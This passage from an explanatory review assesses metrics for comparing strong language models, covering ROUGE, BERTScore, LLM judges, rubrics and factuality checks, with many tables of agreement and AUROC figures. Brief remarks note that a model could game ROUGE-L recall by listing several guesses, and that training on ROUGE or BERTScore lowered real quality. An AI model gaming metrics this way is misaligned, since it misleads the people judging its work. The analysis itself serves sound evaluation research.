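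Janiak and colleagues then tested the detectors against each grader's labels using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows results for Mistral on NQ-Open, prompted without examples.

| Detector | Based on | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
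|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | The model's internal vectors | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Internal vectors of several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much several answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks last when the labels come from ROUGE and first when they come from the judge. With the ROUGE labels, counting tokens beats every detector in the table.

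The study's best-known figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower value; as a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

This was the largest drop among the published detectors, while some results stayed about the same or improved. For Llama without examples, the average score over the three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy.

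Much of the problem comes from the fixed threshold. Janiak and colleagues tested how well the raw scores separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, so answers with higher ROUGE scores were more likely to be correct. BERTScore did worse, at 0.77 and 0.73.

### Why errors linked to length change the order

Santilli and colleagues studied the same problem for uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. They tested eight methods on four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) with four models of about 7 billion parameters. They varied only the correctness function, the rule for judging whether an answer is right. The seven functions were ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, token F1, BERTScore, cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, AlignScore (a model trained to check factual consistency)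 and a prompted LLM judge.

Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. The table gives each function's agreement with them.

| Correctness function | Threshold | Cohen's kappa with each person |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
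| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge | – | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | – | 0.83–0.86 |

The prompt asked for a complete sentence, which explains the zero. With a one-word reference, a threshold of 0.5 rejects every reply longer than three words, so almost no complete sentence passes. A threshold of 0.1 allows replies of up to 19 words. But no single threshold works for every dataset. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 agreed with human judgments much better at 0.1 than at 0.3, and on SimpleQA the reverse was true.

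ROUGE-L recall at a threshold of 1 accepts any reply that contains all the reference's words in order, so extra words don't lower the score. A model could exploit this by listing several guesses, such as "Paris, Lyon or Marseille".

#### Random errors and length errors

A grader that makes random mistakes does not change which method comes out ahead, as Santilli and colleagues prove. Let $A$ be a method's true AUROC, $p$ the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and $q$ the share of rejected answers that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the method's uncertainty scores, their result simplifies to

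$$A_{measured} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

The factor $p+q-1$ is the same for every method, so as long as it is positive, all the methods' scores move towards 0.5 and keep their order, apart from sampling noise.

Errors that depend on length break this rule. Suppose that half of 100 answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are long. The grader accepts only the 25 short correct answers, so it wrongly rejects 25 long ones. Compare two methods:

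- The first calls every long answer uncertain. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because length has nothing to do with correctness here. But all the accepted answers are short, and 50 of the 75 rejected ones are long. Counting ties as half, its measured AUROC is (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83.
- The second detects errors with a true AUROC of 0.8 and ignores length. Here $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 50/75, so its measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.667 × 0.3, or 0.70.

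The useless method therefore wins by a wide margin, and some real methods resemble it. One widely used method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers look less certain. Its scores had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.9 with length. ROUGE-L F1 and BERTScore also correlated with length, at −0.5 to −0.7, while the LLM judge's verdicts did not. So methods that only counted tokens or characters looked competitive under most of the similarity metrics but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore.

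Likewise, if a grader makes errors at the same rate on two models' answers, the gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. If it makes more errors on the wordier model's answers, the worse model can score higher, as the length effects on opinion questions in the previous section also suggest.

### How current benchmarks grade answers

Many factual benchmarks now use an LLM judge that sees the question, the reference and the candidate. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential example, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer. A ChatGPT grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's headline "F-score" is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly,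 and does not measure word overlap.

Wei and colleagues read 300 grades and disagreed with two. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Fifteen of those were correct, so the grader had rejected about 1.6% of the correct answers. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree. With the same rate of grader error, a perfect model would score about 95% if every faulty question counted against it, and small differences in score near that level would mean little.

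In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions and revised the instructions for the grader, GPT-4.1. To find difficult cases, they graded the same replies ten times and read those with the most inconsistent grades. Approximate numbers were one cause of inconsistency, so many numerical reference answers now include an acceptable range. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. A reply that lists several guesses without choosing one counts as not attempted, whereas it could score highly on ROUGE-L recall if one of the guesses were right.

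Accepting ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. That 1.9-point gain is more than half of Gemini's 3.3-point lead over GPT-5 on the final benchmark, though the ranges presumably helped other models too. Haas and colleagues do not report an error rate for the revised grader.

#### Measured error rates

Several papers from 2026 checked their LLM graders:

- *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two people on 400 short answers. Its kappa was 0.97 with one and 0.93 with the other, and theirs with each other was 0.95.
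- *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about legislation, found 88.3% agreement with people. The grader rejected 15% of the correct answers, often because they were not specific enough, and accepted 3% of the wrong ones.
- *ListQA* (2026) scored 3,313 items in lists that models had written. The judge's kappa with people was 0.793, only modestly better than the 0.735 of a ROUGE threshold. ROUGE may do well here because each item is scored separately, with little surrounding text.

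Other checks measure consistency rather than accuracy, since two graders can make the same error and one grader can repeat its own. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. *SanSi* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 regrade 500 answers under reworded instructions, and 97.4% got the same label.

Error rates are much higher when people check the facts instead of comparing the answer with the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators look up the facts behind 400 answers that five systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing, gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

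The first two columns of the table show the average credit each grader withheld from correct answers and the average credit it gave to wrong ones. If a grader treats two models alike, the gap between their average scores is the true accuracy gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of these two averages. The last column shows how much of a ten-point accuracy gap would remain.

| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Score gap for a 10-point accuracy gap |
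|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% | 2.7 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 28.4% | 5.8% | 6.6 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 19.8% | 2.7% | 7.8 |
| LLM judge with retrieved facts | 8.2% | 7.3% | 8.5 |

With exact match or token F1, two models that differ by ten points in accuracy could therefore end up less than three points apart.

The ordinary LLM judge still gave correct answers only four-fifths of the credit they deserved, largely because the references were incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in the dataset are factually correct. Their own grader, in the last row, also consults a note based on Wikipedia when an answer does not match the reference. It was more accurate than the ordinary judge overall, but did worse on answers labelled correct in the dataset.

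## Methods that compare capable models better, and their limits

Other methods check a text directly for errors and missing facts instead of measuring its similarity to a reference. Most now use an LLM judge, so they depend on the judge detecting these errors and omissions.

### Whether judges notice bad text

One way to find out is to damage good texts on purpose. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, took 100 texts from each of six datasets of summaries, story endings, answers and translations. They added typos, invented names, grammatical errors and, in the summaries, shuffled sentences. LLMs then graded the original and the damaged version separately. For each kind of damage, the researchers tested whether the grades fell, and converted the *p*-value into a discernment score:

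$$D = \log_{0.05} p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.05}$$

A *p* of 0.05 gives a score of 1, and a *p* of 0.0025 gives 2. Most of the LLM judges averaged above 1, but only GPT-4 Turbo scored above 1 on the kind of damage it detected worst. Biomedical summaries were the hardest.

Passing this test does not show that a judge can compare strong models. The score depends on a *p*-value over 100 texts, so a small but steady drop in the grades is enough to pass. BERTScore would probably pass a similar test, because it detected nearly all the damage in DEMETR. The judges had a harder task, though, because they were given no reference.

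In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find the poor summaries in SummEval, defined as those that experts rated 3 or lower out of 5. The table shows GPT-4's results.

| Quality | Poor summaries, according to experts | Share of these that GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
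| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the source | 9.6% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% |

Averaging the grades of several judges helped a little. On consistency, the best single judge had an F1 of 0.825 and the best panel of three had 0.847. Larger panels did no better. The researchers picked the best panels using the same data used to score them, so the true gain may be smaller. A panel of three weaker judges did worse on coherence than its best member.

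Even an imperfect judge can be far more sensitive than ROUGE. In the earlier example, two models make a serious error in 5% and 15% of their summaries. The figures for consistency imply that GPT-4 catches 71% of inconsistent summaries and wrongly flags about 4% of the others, so it would flag 7.4% of the first model's summaries and 14.1% of the second's. Detecting this gap with 80% probability takes about 330 summaries per model, compared with about 75,000 for ROUGE-1. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 makes mistakes at the same rate on both models. It also assumes that newer models' errors are as easy to spot as those of the older systems in SummEval, which is doubtful.

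### Checking content units and claims

A judge can also check a text one fact at a time. At TREC, a series of evaluation campaigns for search technology, assessors list the facts, called nuggets, that a good report should contain. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes how they compare every sentence of a report with every nugget. Recall is the share of nuggets that the report states and backs with a citation, and precision is based on how many sentences have citations that support them.

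Checking individual claims should separate strong models better than matching words does, because an error may affect one claim in 15 rather than one word in 60, and a correct paraphrase doesn't lower the score. It did so for the novel summaries described earlier, which ROUGE-L barely separated.

LLMs can do the checking fairly well when the aim is to rank whole systems. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared a fully automatic version of nugget-based evaluation with one in which people wrote the nuggets and matched them to the texts. Kendall's tau between the two system rankings was 0.73 or 0.76, depending on the scoring rule, which means the two versions ordered about 87% of system pairs the same way. Agreement was lower on individual topics.

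Strong models can still get close scores. Liu and colleagues ran four claim-checking methods on the human and LLM summaries described earlier. When they checked claims only against the source document and averaged the results over the four methods, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five models' scores was 1.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset. That is about one claim in a summary with 40 claims.

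These close scores may mean that the models are about equally accurate, but the check has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 did all the checking, and its own summaries scored highest of any model on four of the five datasets. The check also penalises true background information that isn't in the source. Human summaries scored about six points above the models' average on four datasets but five points below it on science news, where writers often explain a finding with facts that the research paper leaves out.

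### Rubrics written for each question

When a task has no fixed set of facts to check, experts can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular question must do. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. Two experts then graded answers from six leading models without knowing which model wrote each one. They filled in the checklist, rated five general qualities from 1 to 5, and ranked the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the ratings.

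For 32 of the questions, the researchers also computed a version of ROUGE-L against answers written by experts.

| Model | Questions solved | Checklist met | Expert rating, 32 questions | ROUGE-L, 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.15 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.78 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.68 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.57 | 41 |
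| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.30 | 41 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.10 | 36 |

ROUGE-L identifies the weakest model but puts the other five within two points of one another, and it gives Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same score. The experts separated all six: in paired tests on the full set of ratings, every model differed from the next in the ranking with a *p* of about one in a million or less. Random subsets of 100 questions were typically enough to reach *p* = 0.01 for every adjacent pair.

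The share of questions solved exaggerates some gaps, because the 60% cut-off falls between the models' averages. Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 10 points on the checklist but by 23 on questions solved. The questions were also unusually hard, because the question writers had to revise them until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This probably spreads the models' scores further apart than ordinary questions would.

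Individual experts often disagreed. The tau between two experts' rankings of the same answers was only 0.34, or 0.43 when the researchers derived the rankings from the checklists. The averages are reliable because they combine so many judgements, but these take a long time to collect. Each expert took about five hours to grade six answers to one question, so 100 questions with two experts each would take about 1,000 hours.

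#### Letting a judge apply the rubric

An LLM judge can apply a rubric much more cheaply than experts can, and the rubric makes its grades more accurate. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, the correlation between a judge's grades and experts' grades rose from 0.20 to 0.63 when the judge received the rubric. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59.

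A judge's agreement with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with one another. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinicians agreed with one another on 84% of rubric items. The judge agreed with them 91% and 85% of the time on two dimensions that had only yes-or-no items.

The choice of rubric matters as much as the choice of judge. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. Rubrics written by people also differ from one another. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts working independently wrote rubrics of about 11 items, and two rubrics for the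 same case differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Like a reference summary, a rubric is therefore limited by what one author considered important.

### Factuality metrics that read the source

A factuality metric compares a summary with its source document instead of a reference summary. Some metrics generate questions and check whether the two texts give the same answers. Others use a trained model or a prompted LLM to judge whether the source supports a statement. In principle, these metrics can detect a wrong number or a dropped "not" however the summary is phrased.

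Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six automatic factuality metrics in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They first trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They classed summaries as easy if the network confidently got them right, and hard if it confidently got them wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. Part of this drop may come from labelling errors, because a summary that people labelled wrongly is likely to be classed as hard.

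Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to a summary raised its scores on four metrics by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was about as much as correcting a factual error, and often more than the gap between small models and much larger ones such as GPT-4. A model that habitually writes such phrases could therefore score higher without being more accurate.

The sixth metric was a prompt for GPT-4o mini. Empty phrases hardly changed its scores, and it reliably scored corrected summaries higher. But it relied partly on the model's prior knowledge. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with common knowledge, and in 3.1% when the researchers altered the source to contradict common knowledge. This could matter for fiction or recent news.

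Factuality metrics also do not measure whether a summary is useful. A single true but trivial sentence can get a perfect score, so researchers need to measure coverage as well.

### Judges that grade one output at a time

LLM judges most often grade each output on a fixed scale. Their grades can reflect the whole text, but they are often coarse and depend on how the prompt describes each quality.

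*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 gave 320 SummEval summaries with expert ratings. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. One likely reason is that the prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, which the experts evidently did not penalise.

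The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the expert ratings from the judges' internal activations. Its predictions usually agreed with the expert ratings better than the judges' own grades did, reaching about 0.56 and 0.60 on fluency. This suggests that the activations contain information missing from the grades. However, the comparison favours the statistical model because it was trained on 1,280 expert ratings.

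Grades also cluster near the top of the scale. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, had GPT-4 grade long answers from 1 to 5. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 4.13, and the 32-billion version averaged 4.10. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, 97% of the larger model's answers and 94% of the smaller model's got a 4 or better. The two models may be about equally good, but a scale on which nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5 leaves little room for a difference to show. The judges' faithfulness grades in RECOM also barely separated the five models.

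A finer grading scale does not necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 could give any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got the same grade 67% of the time.

Errors in grading single answers can cancel out in a model's average score. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to label answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The two graders agreed on only 52% of the answers, but their rankings of the tested models had a correlation of 0.92. However, the tested models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

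A language model used as a grader can disagree with people even when they agree with one another, so its disagreement is not always a matter of taste. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo graded summaries of computer code. On the summaries for which all the human raters agreed, its alpha with them was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python.

### Comparing two outputs directly

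A judge or a person can also read two outputs side by side and choose the better one. This avoids the coarse scale and lets the reader concentrate on the differences. Landesberg tested both methods with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers that already had quality scores.

| | Graded separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, with a tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

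Direct comparison was right 94% of the time when the quality gap was large, but only 66% when it was small. The 80.6% figure is also somewhat inflated, because 500 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. When the task was to pick the best of four answers, a stricter test that compared every pair did worse than grading each answer separately. Landesberg therefore recommends checking a judge on the same kind of decision it will make.

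For two strong models, the 66% is the more relevant figure. Suppose model B's answer really is better than model A's for 60% of prompts. A judge that is right 66.3% of the time would prefer B in

$$0.60 \times 0.663 + 0.40 \times 0.337 \approx 53.3\%$$

of the comparisons. A perfect judge would need about 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, and this one would need about 1,850.

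A judge that must choose between two answers will name a winner even when there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models graded pairs of answers almost equally, 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When they had to pick the better answer, they often changed their choice when asked again. Allowing ties reduces this problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges comparing the relevance of search results declared ties in about 24% to 45% of comparisons, and more often when the two texts were close in quality. When they did choose, they were right at least 85% of the time.

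Recent judges agree fairly well with people about summaries. In the study by Liu and colleagues, five judges made the same choice as the human majority for 72% to 84% of pairs of summaries, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. A third of those pairs included the human-written reference, which people usually ranked above the models' summaries. Agreement may therefore be lower when both summaries come from models.

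### Biases, cost and new versions

Haldar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges were influenced by the order of the two texts, by their style, and by whether the judge had written one of them. This last bias can be large. Liu and colleagues averaged the judges' grades with and without each model's grades for its own summaries. The difference implies that Claude rated its own summaries about 1.15 points higher on faithfulness than the other four judges did, on a five-point scale, and that GPT rated its own about 0.75 points higher on coherence.

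Judges can be biased against either short or long summaries. Li, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated summaries of one or two sentences too harshly, while Llama 3 tended to label long summaries irrelevant. Using judges from several developers can offset some of these biases, but not those the judges share.

A judge can also rank models correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them. When DeepSeek v4-Pro filled in the EuroExec forms, it put the six models in the same order as the experts, but its ratings ran from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. Arnal and colleagues found that the judge agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. They attribute this to its exaggerated scores and do not consider it evidence that the judge represents the experts well.

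Changing the judge can change the result. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.27 with the quality of different answers to the same prompt. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, the correlation was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and researchers who switch judges have to grade the old outputs again. Human evaluation has a similar problem, since the same experts may not be available when the next model comes out.

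### The case for keeping ROUGE and BERTScore

Similarity metrics cost almost nothing to run, and anyone who uses the same settings gets the same score. They avoid the bias that a language model used as a judge can have towards its own writing, and researchers can compare the scores with those in older papers. The metrics may also catch gross failures, such as answers on the wrong subject.

ROUGE and BERTScore both scored answers to the right question above answers to the wrong one in RECOM, and ROUGE-L correctly ranked Mistral Large last in EuroExec. A sudden drop in either score between two versions of a system tested on the same items is a good reason to read some outputs.

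But the metrics miss some gross failures, including the poor novel summaries and the summaries with missing endings in the studies above. Repeatability does not help in these cases, because rerunning the metric repeats the error.

ROUGE and BERTScore become even less reliable when developers try to raise them. Li, Chang and colleagues trained small models to maximise different scores and had GPT-4 grade the results. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 3.21 out of 5 before this training, 2.62 after training on ROUGE-L and 2.47 after training on BERTScore. Training it to maximise scores from a small model that had learned from quality ratings raised the average to 3.74.

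hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), a guide for developers, advises against these metrics for most applications. It recommends studying a system's actual errors and writing a pass-or-fail check for each kind. For example, an estate agent's assistant should never suggest viewings that are not available. The guide still considers similarity useful for search and for measuring how varied a system's outputs are.

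ROUGE and BERTScore are reasonable for quickly flagging problems during development, but a lead of a point or two should not be used to decide which of two strong models is better.

### A reporting procedure for two strong models

Suppose researchers want to compare models A and B on 500 news articles, each with one reference summary. The results below are invented.

1. Before looking at any scores, they write down the settings: the model versions and prompts, the ROUGE program and whether it reduces words to their stems, and the encoder, layer and rescaling for BERTScore. They also decide which result will count as the main one.
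2. They compute the scores and each model's random-pairing floor.
3. They report the length of the summaries and repeat the comparison on articles for which the two models wrote about the same amount.
4. They calculate the difference between A and B for each article, and report the average difference with a 95% interval and an effect size.
5. They have people compare the summaries of a random sample of articles without knowing which model wrote which.

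The first four steps might give these results for ROUGE-1:

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 0.8 |
| Random-pairing floor | 21.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Score above the floor | 20.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |
| Average length in words | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| ROUGE-1 lead on 210 articles with similar lengths | – | – | 0.2 |

If the differences between the two scores again have a standard deviation of 10 points across articles, the margin of error is 0.88 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.08 to 1.68 points. The effect size is 0.8/10 = 0.08, which is very small. On the 210 articles with similar lengths, the interval runs from −1.15 to 1.55 points. ROUGE-1 therefore gives no good reason to prefer A, and more than half of A's lead also appears when the summaries are scored against the wrong references. The researchers would report BERTScore the same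 way.

In the last step, three readers compare the two summaries of each of 200 articles, shown in random order, and can call a tie. At least two of the three prefer B for 104 articles and A for 70, and the other 26 have no clear winner. If each of those 26 counts as half a win, B wins 58.5% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 65%. The researchers can then report that readers preferred B on this kind of article, even though A had the higher ROUGE score. If the readers also mark factual errors and missing facts, the researchers can explain why.

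An LLM judge can extend the comparison to the other 300 articles if its choices match the readers' often enough on the first 200. The researchers should use a judge from a developer that made neither model, show it each pair of summaries in both orders, and count a tie whenever its choice changes with the order. They should also report the judge's exact version and how often its choices matched the readers'.

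If the readers had shown no preference, 200 articles would have been too few to conclude that the models were equal, because detecting a true split of 53% to 47% with 80% probability takes about 2,200 comparisons.
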